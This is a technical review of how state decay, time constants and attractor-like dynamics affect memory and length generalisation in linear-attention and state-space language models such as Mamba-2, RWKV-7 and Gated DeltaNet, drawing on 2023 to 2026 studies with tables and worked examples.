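For their 2025 comparison of decay formulas, Qin and colleagues used about 10 billion tokens to train models that differed only in their decays. They then ran each model on 2,048 tokens of Shakespeare and recorded the median decay in every layer. The table covers the models with a separate decay for each channel. Its losses (lower is better) are for the largest size, about 1.45 billion parameters.

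| Decay formula | Layer medians | Time constant (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | around 0.8, all above 0.6 | around 4.5, all above 2 | 2.513 |
| HGRN2 | near 0.2 in some layers | 0.6 in those layers | 2.526 |
| Gated linear attention | near 0.2 in some layers | 0.6 in those layers | 2.530 |
| LightNet | nearly 1 (mean decay 0.97) | 33 at the mean decay | 2.561 |
| Mamba-2 without its learned offset | almost all below 0.4 | almost all below 1.1 | 2.585 |

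Qin and colleagues conclude that median decays around 0.8 work best and that decays should not be close to 0 or 1. A decay of 0.8 has a time constant of 4.5 tokens and a retention horizon of 31 tokens, which seems very short for a language model.

Qin and colleagues then designed a simpler formula, a sigmoid with a learned offset, and varied the decay at which training started. Starting at 0.99, a time constant of about 100 tokens, gave the best overall results, but the differences were small. Starting values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 led to losses of 2.516, 2.512 and 2.511. When they added a term like the delta rule's to the transition, raising the starting value also lowered the loss, from 2.508 to 2.498 with one decay per channel.

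The two findings are compatible because one concerns the decays after training and the other concerns them before training. In most layers, the median fell below its starting value during training. TransNormerLLM's fixed decays were very close to 1 in this comparison. (The formula published for that model would make the lower layers fade much faster, so the version tested probably used a slower schedule.) When Qin and colleagues made these decays trainable, most medians also dropped, to around 0.8, and the loss improved slightly, from 2.552 to 2.545.

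A high starting value may help because training can make a slow channel fade faster more easily than it can make a fast channel fade more slowly. With a decay of 0.99, a write from 100 tokens ago still has 37 percent of its strength, so the training gradient can reflect whether it was useful. With a decay of 0.8, only about two ten-billionths of it remains, and the gradient carries almost no information about such distant tokens. Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with Orvieto and colleagues' finding that long time constants were difficult to learn with the Linear Recurrent Unit.

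A median decay of 0.8 is also consistent with some channels decaying much more slowly. For example, a layer with all 100 channels at 0.8 has the same median as a layer with 90 channels at 0.8 and 10 at 0.999. After 100 tokens, the first layer has lost practically everything, but the ten slow channels in the second still have 90 percent of their contents. A median also doesn't show occasional resets, or the few heads in some trained Mamba-2 models that hardly fade at all.

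The evidence against decays near 1 comes mostly from LightNet, an unusual case. Its decay is the ratio of successive normalisers, as in a running average, so the time constant of every channel grows as the text gets longer. Qin and colleagues attribute its weak results to the same dilution that affected early linear attention. When they derived LightNet's keys from its decays, the mean decay rose from 0.97 to 0.99 and the loss rose from 2.561 to 2.620. These results are evidence against making nearly every channel slow, but we can infer little from them about whether a few slow channels are useful.

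A median of 0.8 also doesn't seem to be best for every design. Kimi Linear's median is far lower, and the medians of Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 are higher. All three models combine decay with the delta rule and have softmax layers for distant text, so their linear layers may need different time constants from those of a model without softmax attention.

### Order and memory at the start of training

Starting decays affect whether a layer can represent the order of tokens, as well as how far back it can reach. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes two failed runs from a small pilot study, whose linear layers had a decay for each channel and no position encoding. The layers represented token order but had no memory when all channels started with fast decay, and had memory but did not represent order when all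 channels started with slow decay.

With a decay of 0.999, a write from one token ago is only 0.1 percent stronger than an equal write from two tokens ago, so it is hard to tell from their strengths which came first. With a decay of 0.78, the difference is 28 percent, but less than a thousandth of any write remains after 28 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues therefore spread the starting decays from about 0.78 to 0.999, which correspond to time constants of 4 to 1,000 tokens, and let training adjust them.

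The pilot is weak evidence for the value of this spread. The remark about the failed runs includes no measurements. The models had only about a million parameters and trained on sequences of 96 tokens. Even with the spread decays, the hybrid models never learned the retrieval task. They scored about 6 percent, below the 8.3 percent expected from guessing. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this failure to leaving out the delta rule.

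Qin and colleagues provide better evidence that decay conveys token order. In their models, adding position encodings made almost no difference unless the decays were close to 1, as in LightNet. They attribute the small effect to decay, which already gives nearby tokens more weight.

Rickenbach and colleagues compared eigenvalues before and after training in six kinds of model. In S4, an early state-space model with fixed transitions, the eigenvalues started mostly between 0.5 and 1 in magnitude and became sharply concentrated around 1. The Linear Recurrent Unit's eigenvalues started near 1 and often drifted away, and Mamba-2's distribution also changed substantially. Linear attention largely kept its initial distribution.

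Rickenbach and colleagues analysed the normalised version of linear attention from 2020, whose state matrix has no decay to learn, so that last result does not mean that linear attention failed to learn a suitable one. They use "eigenvalue" for the ratio of successive normalisers. For a fixed query, this ratio approaches 1 as the text gets longer, almost regardless of the weights, so it is not surprising that training left the overall distribution much the same.

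### Tasks that need long memory

Rickenbach and colleagues also compared the eigenvalues of the same architectures trained on five tasks. Three tasks required information from the whole sequence: evaluating long nested expressions, classifying film reviews read one byte at a time, and classifying images read pixel by pixel. The models that did well on these had many eigenvalues near 1, at least in the first layer. More eigenvalues lay near 0 on the other two tasks, recalling paired items and predicting Wikipedia text, where a model also benefits from discarding most of what it reads. The pattern is least certain for nested expressions, because all the models did fairly poorly on them.

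As with the plot of RWKV-4's decays, these peaks near 1 cannot be converted into time constants. The histograms also show the eigenvalues of individual steps, not their products. Given the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, one would expect slow modes for film reviews. But the eigenvalues alone do not show whether positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions along those modes, which was the main evidence for integration in the earlier networks.

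Two changes to the architecture support the link between task and decay. Rickenbach and colleagues fixed Mamba-2's step size so that its decay no longer depended on the input. On nested expressions, where every token matters, this version performed much like S4 and kept all its eigenvalues close to 1. They also placed a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, before each layer, and eigenvalues near 0 generally became more common. On the paired-items task, softmax attention and Mamba-2 had needed two layers, the first mostly retaining information and the second selecting from it. With the convolution, one selective layer was enough. The slow eigenvalues in the original first layer had apparently served to connect neighbouring tokens, which does not need a long memory.

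When a task requires perfect integration, training can produce eigenvalues of 1. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network to reproduce the outputs of a linear-attention layer. Its recurrent part consisted of separate integrators, each storing one number and having its own trained decay λ, which the design did not require to be 1. Each integrator's input was a product of two trained combinations of the current token's entries, which is enough to form one entry of an outer product of value and key. A multiplication after the recurrence could combine the stored products with a query.

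A network with 100 recurrent units was trained to imitate an attention layer that had random weights and took tokens with 4 entries. After training, Zucchet and colleagues could remove 86 of the units without changing the function the network computed. Ten of the remaining 14 were perfect integrators (λ = 1) and held the accumulated products of keys and values. The other four had no memory (λ = 0) and held the current query. A linear readout could reconstruct the accumulated products and the query almost exactly.

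Ten is also the smallest possible number for this layer. A 4 × 4 state matrix has 16 entries, but one can rewrite the layer so that its keys and values are equal, provided the matrix that computes the values is invertible. The state is then symmetric, so only 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 of its entries are independent. The network learned this compact solution although it had many more units than it needed.

If the input stopped, the four query units would return to zero in one step and the ten integrators would keep their values. The trained network thus divides sharply into neutral and fast directions, unlike the gradual spread in the Kimi models. However, the fast directions do not protect the stored sum, because a disturbance to any integrator would remain in the state.

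This experiment shows that gradient descent can find exact integration when the task requires it. The layer being imitated is a perfect integrator, so any decay below 1 would have produced errors that grew with sequence length. Ordinary text does not require such exact integration.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained their networks on a task closer to weighing evidence. Each sequence gave examples of a linear relation between inputs and targets, then a new input whose target the network had to predict. The networks learned the same method that linear-attention layers typically learn. In its basic form, the state sums the products of inputs and targets, and the prediction is this sum multiplied by the new input and a learned scale. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2 + 8 = 10, and a scale of 0.2 gives the correct prediction of 6 for a new input of 3. An example's contribution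 to the sum doesn't depend on its position, so a channel that faded noticeably within the sequence would give too much weight to the latest examples.

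## When the state fades too little: failures beyond the training length, 2024 to 2026

Some Mamba-2 heads come very close to perfect integration after training on ordinary text, even though such text does not require it. This appears to do harm on long texts.

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba-2 could not reliably recall even the last few thousand tokens of a long text, though a fading state should lose old tokens and keep recent ones however long the text is. They hid a five-digit passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model found it almost every time in texts of up to about 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even when the passkey was close to the end.

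### Heads that hardly fade

Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to forget. They calculated how much of the first token's write each head still held later in the text. In layer 38, three of the eight heads they plotted kept more than 0.997 of it after 8,000 tokens. With a constant decay, e^(−8,000/τ) = 0.997, so the time constant is at least

τ = 8,000 / |ln 0.997| = 8,000 / 0.0030 ≈ 2.7 million tokens

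Such a head would still hold 96 percent of the write after 100,000 tokens. In practice it is a perfect integrator.

Growth of the state is stronger evidence that a head is overfull than high retention alone. Mamba-2 uses one step size for both forgetting and writing, so a head that keeps its contents may also be writing very little and need not be overfull. A leaky integrator would level off under a constant input, but when Chen and colleagues gave a 370-million-parameter model a text consisting only of line breaks, the mean and variance of some heads' states changed sharply beyond the training length. In one head in layer 38, a few channels accounted for most of the growth.

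They then made the models forget more without retraining them. In one method, they multiplied every decay by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The first factor limits the time constant to 10,000 tokens, so at most 4 percent of a write remains after 32,000 tokens. The second shrinks the whole state by a quarter for the same inputs, without changing the balance between old and new tokens.

Their other method limits the state to a sliding window of recent inputs by subtracting the contributions of older ones. Suppose a one-number state with a decay of 0.9 receives the inputs 2, 5 and 3. It ends at 9.12, of which the first input contributes 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Subtracting this leaves 7.5, the state that the last two inputs alone would have produced. This works because the state is a weighted sum of its writes. Both methods improved prediction on long texts, though the first method made it worse on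 short ones.

### How long the training texts must be

Chen and colleagues suggest that the state is too large for the training texts. If everything in a text fits into the state, the model can do well in training without learning to discard anything. As they trained a model from scratch on texts of 512 tokens, its retrieval improved within that length but slowly got worse beyond it.

To find out when forgetting appears, they trained models of several sizes on texts of different lengths and tested them on a million tokens. A model passed if its loss never exceeded twice its highest loss within the training length. The shortest sufficient training length, in thousands of tokens, followed the line

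T = 5.172 N − 4.469

where N is the number of entries in the model's whole state, in millions. For the model with 370 million parameters, N is 12.9 and T is about 62,000 tokens. The fit is very close but rests on at most five models. For the next larger one, with N = 19.3, the line gives about 95,000 tokens. That model still did poorly at training lengths below 128,000, and the team could not afford to go further.

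The 370-million-parameter model could still recall information over long texts after learning to forget. With further training on long texts, it retrieved the passkey almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens. The maximum text length for accurate retrieval grew exponentially with state size. However, the filler around the passkey repeats the same few sentences, so a longer text contains hardly any more information to store.

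### States that training never produced

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer a different explanation. Training usually starts every text from an empty state, so a model encounters only the states that short texts produce. On a longer text the state moves outside this range, and the rest of the network has never learned to use it.

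They give the training length of the published Mamba-2 models as 2,048 tokens, while Chen and colleagues give 8,000 for the same models. Gu helped design Mamba-2, so the shorter figure is more likely to be right. If so, the models could find the passkey at up to four times their training length before they failed.

In the smallest published model, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. The state of a perfect integrator of unrelated inputs would grow by about as much, since its typical size increases with the square root of the number of tokens. A few heads caused the growth, while most were stable.

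Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then trained the published models for another 100 steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, with different starting states. The table shows how well the models predicted text of up to 32,000 tokens afterward.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | slightly better | still failed | still failed |
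| Noise matched to each head's final states | much better | much better | still failed |
| Final state from a different text | worked | worked | worked |
| Final state from the preceding part of the same text | worked | worked | worked |

In the third method, state passing, the model still starts from an empty state one time in ten so that it keeps the ability to begin a text. With 500 training steps, state passing extended good prediction from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also helped on tasks that depend on distant information. Small models that learned to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 47 percent of characters right at length 300 with state passing, and 27 percent without it.

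The results in the table fit the explanation well, because the more realistic the starting states were, the more models recovered. Starting from the final state of an unrelated text worked just as well as training on a continuous long text.

### Overload or unfamiliar states

Both groups found that the failure is worse in larger models and after more training, comes from a minority of heads, and disappears when models are trained on longer texts. They also agree that early tokens interfere with the use of recent ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's predictions after 8,192 tokens with and without the beginning of the text. The first few tokens still had a large effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions, but state passing greatly reduced it.

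The success of the sliding window fits both explanations, because a state built only from recent tokens is less crowded and also closer to those the model saw in training. The size of the state is more informative. After state passing, the smallest model had a larger state than before at almost every position, yet it handled long texts well, so a large state is not harmful in itself.

The text of line breaks is also evidence against simple overload, because it contains almost no information but made the states grow just as other texts did. Interference between random keys grows gradually, with the square root of the number of writes, so going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raises it by only about 41 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that recall in single layers declined smoothly as they added more pairs. A passkey counts as correct only if all five digits are right, which makes a gradual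 decline look steeper, but a fall from nearly perfect to zero suggests an additional cause.

The 2026 paper *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* tests capacity more directly, on tables of data instead of text. Linear-attention models trained on up to 1,000 rows got worse at two to four times that number. Optimising the state directly produced one that worked well on long tables, so a state of that size could hold what the task needed, but the models' own updates did not produce it. Additive linear attention, which never forgets, degraded less than DeltaNet and gated linear attention, so a lack of forgetting cannot be the only cause.

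Chen and colleagues also started training texts from the final state of the previous one, in chains of 12 by default, but their models failed when the training length was below the threshold. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, however, obtained good results from texts of 2,048 tokens. These results need not conflict, because one test used a million tokens and the other up to 256,000, but they leave open whether state passing is enough at any length.

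Measuring the decays of the slow heads before and after state passing would better separate the explanations. If the decays fell, the model would have learned to forget. If the heads remained near-perfect integrators, the rest of the network must have learned to read their growing states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the distribution of states stopped changing much after state passing, which suggests that the update changed, but they did not report the decays.

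### Newer models and hybrids

The failure of the published Mamba-2 models is still a standard test case. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) that the 1.3-billion-parameter model retrieved a hidden item every time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. Additional ordinary training did not change this. Training with dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's inputs to zero, raised retrieval to 100 percent at 16,000 tokens and to between 23 and 45 percent at 32,000, depending on the version. Longer training also made transformers worse beyond their training length, so this kind of overfitting is not specific to recurrent states. Architecture also matters, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 model predicted text well at lengths where Mamba-2 faltered (*Mamba-3*, 2026).

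RWKV-7 fails much later but more severely. *SANE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 400-million-parameter model, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, on streams of up to 100 million tokens. Most entries of its state stayed small, but a few heads began to show unusually large values at about 528,000 tokens. Near 20 million tokens, the norm of the state passed 10^19 and the calculation broke down. Accumulation alone cannot explain a norm this large, because 20 million writes of size 10 add up to at most 200 million. The transitions must also have amplified the state, which RWKV-7's update allows.

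Lin and colleagues limited the state by passing each entry S through τ tanh(S/τ) after every 16 tokens, where τ is a limit the model computes for each head. This leaves small entries almost unchanged and keeps large ones below τ. After 100 million tokens, a version with a fairly tight limit scored 33.5 percent on mathematics problems, compared with about 44 percent for the original model on short texts. With looser limits, the calculation stayed finite but accuracy fell to almost zero, so bounding the state is not enough to keep it usable.

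The evidence for hybrids is less direct, because their softmax layers can hide a failure in the recurrent ones. Kimi Linear, for example, retrieves perfectly even with its recurrent state set to zero. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that hybrids need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. The softmax layers can also fail. In *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens had to find a passkey in about 2,000 tokens. The Mamba model found it 76 percent of the time, the hybrid 53 percent and the attention model 12 percent. The hybrid and attention models did worse because their attention layers had not been trained on positions past 1,024.

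Developers mostly deal with the problem by training on long texts. *Priming* (2026) notes that quality degrades beyond a model's training window and that extending the window of its hybrids normally takes another stage of training on long documents. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers that was trained on 512,000 tokens at a time and scored better than its predecessor at a million tokens. None of these results shows whether a current hybrid's recurrent layers would fail as Mamba-2 did if they had to work without attention.

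Too little forgetting can harm performance even within the training length. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, Mia and Amini (2026) changed the decays of Qwen3.5, a family of hybrids in which three out of four layers are Gated DeltaNet. Squaring every decay, which halves its time constant, shortened the models' written reasoning on one set of mathematics problems by 12 to 23 percent, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower decay lengthened the reasoning and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. Both changes moved the decays away from their trained values, but only slower decay was clearly harmful. Some of the differences in accuracy arose because longer reasoning hit the token limit more often.

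### What enters a slow mode

A perfect integrator accumulates noise and irrelevant input as fully as signal, and in a language model every token can write to the state.

*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) puts a limit on what slowness can achieve. If tokens write at random and every write fades with time constant τ, an item stored Δ tokens ago is retrievable as long as

e^(−Δ/τ) ≥ c √(τ/d)

where d measures the size of the memory and c is a constant. The left side is what remains of the item. The right side is the interference from other writes, which a slower state also keeps for longer. With d = 1,000 and c = 1, the greatest retrievable distance is 115 tokens for τ = 100 and 184 tokens for τ = 368, the best value. It then falls to 47 tokens for τ = 900 and to nothing for τ = 1,000.

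This trade-off assumes that every token writes equally strongly. If only one token in 100 wrote to a head, the interference would be ten times smaller at the same time constant, so the head's state could fade much more slowly. In the sentiment networks, neutral words hardly moved the state along its slow direction. In linear attention, the key, the value and the write strength have to provide this selectivity.

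Long recall still requires the state to fade slowly. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. Additive linear attention got 91 percent right, while Kimi Delta Attention, with the same state size, got 49 percent because many of its channels had not learned to stop erasing their contents.

In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured slowness and access in a Gated DeltaNet model without softmax layers. For slowness, they counted the directions of the state that keep at least 37 percent of a write between a hidden passage and the question about it. For access, they measured how much of the passage's key lay within those directions. They then rescaled the weights that compute the decays so that some heads faded more slowly.

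| Text length and model | Slow directions, all heads | Share of the key in them | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, original | 1,036 | 10.1% | 8.6 |
| 8,000 tokens, rescaled | 1,308 | 15.0% | 32.9 |
| 32,000 tokens, original | 984 | 9.6% | 10.1 |
| 32,000 tokens, rescaled | 1,109 | 18.2% | 30.5 |

At 32,000 tokens, the number of slow directions rose by only 13 percent, while the share of the key that reached them almost doubled and retrieval tripled. The rescaling changed both the number and the share, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but the improvement in retrieval tracked the share more closely. Liu and colleagues also kept some fast directions, since the model needs them to clear its state when the context changes.

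## Whether slow modes amount to attractors, 2024 to 2026

A slow direction preserves whatever reaches it, including errors. A line attractor also removes some errors, because states that leave the line return to it. We can test whether a linear-attention layer does the same by holding its gates constant, stopping its writes and observing where its state settles.

### Resting states under constant gates

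Without writes, each step multiplies the state S by the same transition matrix A, so a resting state must satisfy S = SA. This equation is linear, so its solutions are either zero alone or a line, plane or larger flat space through zero, which rules out having, for example, exactly three resting states.

If two channels have decays of 1 and 0.5 and each value is a single number, then without new input the state (2, 5) moves to (2, 2.5), then (2, 1.25), and approaches (2, 0). Every state of the form (s, 0) is a fixed point. A perturbation from (2, 0) off this line, to (2, 1), decays, while one along it, to (3, 0), persists. The line therefore meets the full definition of a line attractor, and the system has the same eigenvalues as Kleinfeld's two-unit network. With 64 entries per value, the line becomes a 64-dimensional space.

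| Design, with constant gates and no writes | Speed of fading | Resting states | Effect of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive linear attention | no fading in any direction | every state | stays |
| One decay below 1 (RetNet, Mamba-2) | the same in every direction of a head | zero only | fades as fast as the stored value |
| Channel decays of exactly 1 and 0.5 | none in one channel, fast in the other | a line | stays along the line, fades across it |
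| Channel decays of 0.999 and 0.5 (possible in Eagle, GLA and Finch) | slow in one channel, fast in the other | zero only | fades slowly along the line, quickly across it |
| Decay with rotation (Mamba-3) | the same within each rotating pair | zero only | spirals to zero |

Only the third row passes all three tests exactly. No gated model can match it because the gates always stay below 1, though GLA's can come very close. Kimi Linear's heads, with their gradual spread of time constants, fall somewhere between the second and fourth rows.

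Resembling a line attractor can be a disadvantage. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* compares Mamba-3's rotating pairs with pairs that have one slow and one fast mode. In the slow-and-fast pairs, the fast mode dies out first and the state lines up with the slow direction, as it would near a line attractor. On a scaled measure of accuracy, the rotating version scored 100 on parity and 95 on counting modulo 3, while the slow-and-fast version scored 3 and below 1. The gap was smaller on simple arithmetic, at 96 against 82. These tasks need a state that moves through a cycle, which is not possible along a line.

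### The choice of token

Text has no input-free intervals like those between eye-movement commands, so a gated layer has no natural resting condition. The same GLA channel may decay slowly when one token is repeated and quickly when another is.

The dependence on the token is even stronger under the delta rule. Suppose DeltaNet repeatedly reads a token with key (1, 0), value 3 and b = 0.5. From (2, 5), the state moves to (2.5, 5), then (2.75, 5), and approaches (3, 5). Every state (3, y) is a fixed point, and nearby states converge to this line, so the layer has a line attractor. Repeating a token with key (0, 1) produces a line at right angles to the first. If the two tokens alternate, only one state is unchanged after each round.

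A repeated key leaves all but one direction of key space neutral, whereas a line attractor has few neutral directions and many fast ones.

Constant writes can also remove a resting state. Suppose a layer has two channels, with decays of 1 and 0.5. If a repeated token keeps writing 3 to the first channel, that channel's total grows forever. If the token writes 3 only to the second channel, the state settles on the line (s, 6), where s is the first channel's unchanged value. Any attractor in these layers therefore depends on both the layer and the particular token being repeated.

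### When a slow line is enough

Brain circuits cannot hold an eigenvalue at exactly the neutral value either. Ságodi and colleagues argue that this hardly matters over the time that a task takes. One of their examples has two units that inhibit each other. In continuous time, the activities x1 and x2 change at the rates

−x1 + max(0, 1 − w x2)

−x2 + max(0, 1 − w x1)

With w = 1, every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. After a disturbance, the sum of the two activities quickly returns to 1, while their difference keeps its new value.

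Setting w to 0.99 destroys this line attractor and leaves one resting state, at about (0.5025, 0.5025). The sum still settles with a time constant of about 0.5, but the difference fades with a time constant of 100. With w = 1.01, the difference grows equally slowly until the state reaches (1, 0) or (0, 1). In both cases, a line of slow states remains where the resting states used to be, and it still attracts nearby states.

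Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem of Fenichel's to show that this holds generally. If the set of resting states is connected and bounded, the rule is smooth enough, and the pull towards the set is uniformly strong, then any small enough change in the rule leaves a set of the same shape close to the original. States near the new set still approach it, and states on it drift slowly. The average memory error after a time t is at most t times the greatest speed on the set. In the example with w = 0.99, the difference between the units is at most about 1 and changes at a rate of at most about 0.01, so it loses no more than 0.1 in 10 units of time.

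Conversely, if a network has a slow, attracting set of this kind, changing its rule by no more than the drift would turn the set into a true continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold an angle or to update it from a velocity signal, adding noise to the state during training. The networks developed slow rings, and their errors stayed within the bound over the 256 steps used in training. Over much longer times, the errors varied widely between networks because the stored angle drifted to one of a limited number of stable points, and rings with fewer points lost more information.

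A gated channel fits this description while its gates stay constant. With decays of 0.999 and 0.5, the state (2, 5) becomes about (1.98, 0.005) after 10 tokens. It is then almost on the slow line and has lost 1 percent of its position along it. After 100 tokens, the loss is 9.5 percent, within the bound of 10 percent.

Not all of the theorem's conditions hold for these heads. The theorem requires a bounded line, and a linear channel's line is infinitely long, but this matters little because we can calculate the drift along it directly. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the state to move quickly towards the line. This excludes a single RetNet head, where everything decays at the same rate, and weakens the result for heads with a gradual spread of time constants. The theorem also assumes a fixed update rule, but the gates change from token to token as the model reads a text.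 The theorem therefore supports calling a head an approximate line or plane attractor only over passages where the same few channels stay slow.

### Errors that an affine update cannot remove

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, make the strongest case against treating these memories as attractors. Their argument concerns affine updates, which have the form

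h (new) = A h + b

where A and b may depend on the token but not on the state h. The standard linear-attention updates all have this form. Even the delta rule is affine, although it reads the state before writing, because the value it reads is a linear function of the state.

Suppose a network has to track the order of three cups as someone swaps them. It represents each order g by a state c_g. Some sequences of moves, such as swapping the same two cups twice, restore every order. Combining several affine updates gives another affine update, so the whole sequence has some overall A and b. If the network tracks the cups exactly, the sequence has to return every representation to itself:

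A c_g + b = c_g

Subtracting this equation for one order from the same equation for another removes b and leaves

A (c_g − c_g') = c_g − c_g'

A therefore leaves the difference between any two representations unchanged, and so also any combination of such differences. These are the directions that separate one order from another. If the state contains an error δ in these directions, the sequence turns c_g + δ into

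A (c_g + δ) + b = c_g + δ

and the error survives intact. An update that depends on the state does not have this limitation, because it can act differently near each representation and pull nearby states towards all of them. Chung and colleagues extend the proof to networks with several states for the same order, as long as the average state for each order stays the same over the sequence and differs from the others.

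A trained network is never exact, so each cycle adds a small new error and nothing removes the old ones. If two representations are 2 units apart and every cycle adds 0.002 in the same direction, the error reaches the halfway point after 500 cycles. Errors with random signs would partly cancel and take roughly 250,000 cycles to get that far. The theorem therefore does not imply that an affine network must fail within any particular length.

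### How far the networks got

Chung and colleagues measured these lengths by training networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens and testing them on sequences of up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6 and tracking permutations of three items. The delta-rule models could use negative eigenvalues. The table gives the greatest length at which each network got at least 90 percent right, using the better of its one-layer and two-layer versions.

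| Network | Parity | Modulo 6 | Three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | did not learn |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Recurrent network with token-dependent gates | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Recurrent network with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recurrent network with state-dependent gates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
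| Transformer | 60 | 60 | did not learn |

The last two recurrent networks are nonlinear in their state, and they passed every test. The other recurrent models are affine, and they did well on parity because a slightly wrong state can still be read correctly. If a head stores even as 1 and odd as −1, a state of 1.1 becomes −1.1 and then 1.1 again. The error persists, but the sign is always right. Counting modulo 6 spaces six states around a circle, so an error of 30 degrees is enough to confuse two neighbours, compared with 90 degrees for parity.

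The network with token-dependent gates is an apparent exception, since it is affine and still reached 1,000 on permutations, but it did not do so reliably. Over three training runs with the same settings, the two-layer version averaged 467, with a standard deviation of 462, while both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 every time.

Chung and colleagues also added a little random noise at token 20 to the states of one-layer networks tracking three items, then followed the difference from an undisturbed copy that read the same tokens. In the tanh network, about five millionths of the disturbance remained at token 1,000. At token 60, 26 percent remained in Mamba and 94 percent in Mamba-3. In the network with token-dependent gates, the disturbance had grown about 400-billion-fold by token 500.

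That network could still answer correctly at token 500, because the distances between its representations had grown too. Whether it answers correctly depends on the size of the errors relative to these distances. Chung and colleagues found that the time at which the ratio of error to distance passed one half predicted how far a network would get, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The networks typically failed when the ratio was close to 1.

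The same ratio explains why Mamba's decay did not help. Suppose a head stores one of two values, 1 or −1, with an error of 0.1, and multiplies its state by 0.99 at each token. After 100 tokens, the values have shrunk to 0.37 and −0.37 and the error to 0.037. The error is still a tenth of the stored value, and a new error of a given size is now 2.7 times as large relative to that value. Decay removes errors without weakening the signal only when the errors and the signal are in different channels.

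Only some nonlinearities correct errors. When Chung and colleagues replaced tanh with other functions, networks that set negative numbers to zero or sorted pairs of numbers still reached 1,000 on permutations. Networks that only normalised the whole state failed, probably because normalisation shrinks or enlarges almost all directions equally. The experiments cover small networks and groups of symbolic states, and they do not lead Chung and colleagues to conclude that affine models are unsuitable for language.

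### Graded totals and separate states

A line attractor would also fail the test that these networks failed. On the line in Kleinfeld's network, (2, −2) and (3, −3) represent different totals, and the difference between them lies along the line. An error in this direction persists forever, as the theorem requires of an affine network. No memory for a continuous quantity can avoid this, because a total that is wrong by 0.5 is also a valid total. Similarly, the sentiment LSTM's nonlinearity could not have distinguished a word misread as positive from a positive word.

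The theorem therefore separates affine from nonlinear networks mainly in tasks with a limited number of distinct states. An affine network can still shrink errors in all the other directions, as a channel with a decay of 0.5 does. This is the only correction that a line attractor provides.

Nonlinear networks' ability to correct errors can be a weakness when they store graded quantities. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained GRUs and LSTMs to track an angle from a velocity signal. Most of these networks broke the ring of possible angles into stable points separated by saddles, so a stored angle slid to the nearest stable point, as if rounded. A network that divides each unit's input by pooled activity kept a smoother ring with less drift. A linear channel avoids this rounding because its resting states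 are either the whole line or zero alone.

Input can also correct errors in an affine memory. The theorem applies to sequences that preserve every possible state, which a token giving the answer does not. If a delta-rule head stores 3.2 under a key instead of 3, writing 3 under that key with b = 1 removes the error. Text that repeats its facts can therefore keep such a memory accurate, but a long series of swaps that never restates the current order cannot.

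A different limit applies when the memory holds probabilities, because an affine layer cannot divide by the sum of its own contents. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be under cup A or cup B, and a clue has a probability of 0.9 if the coin is under A and 0.1 if it is under B. Multiplying gives 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. An affine layer can do the multiplication but not the division. Siems and colleagues prove that without the division, some sequences make the state shrink exponentially. They suggest alternating linear updates with occasional nonlinear normalisation.

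### Recurrent fast-weight programmers

One way to make the memory depend on its own state is to feed its output back into the network that writes to it. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, did this with DeltaNet. In their Recurrent Delta Net, the key is

k_t = W x_t + R tanh(o_(t-1))

where x_t is the token's vector, o_(t-1) is the head's previous output and W and R are trained matrices. The value, the query and the write strength receive the same kind of feedback. Since the output depends on the state, an error in the state now changes what the head writes and erases next. The update is no longer affine, so the theorem does not rule out correction.

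The Delta RNN uses feedback differently. It multiplies a softmax of the previous output by a second fast-weight matrix, which has its own delta rule, and adds the result to the new output. Both matrices still have affine updates, but the output vector also becomes part of the recurrent state, and its update is nonlinear.

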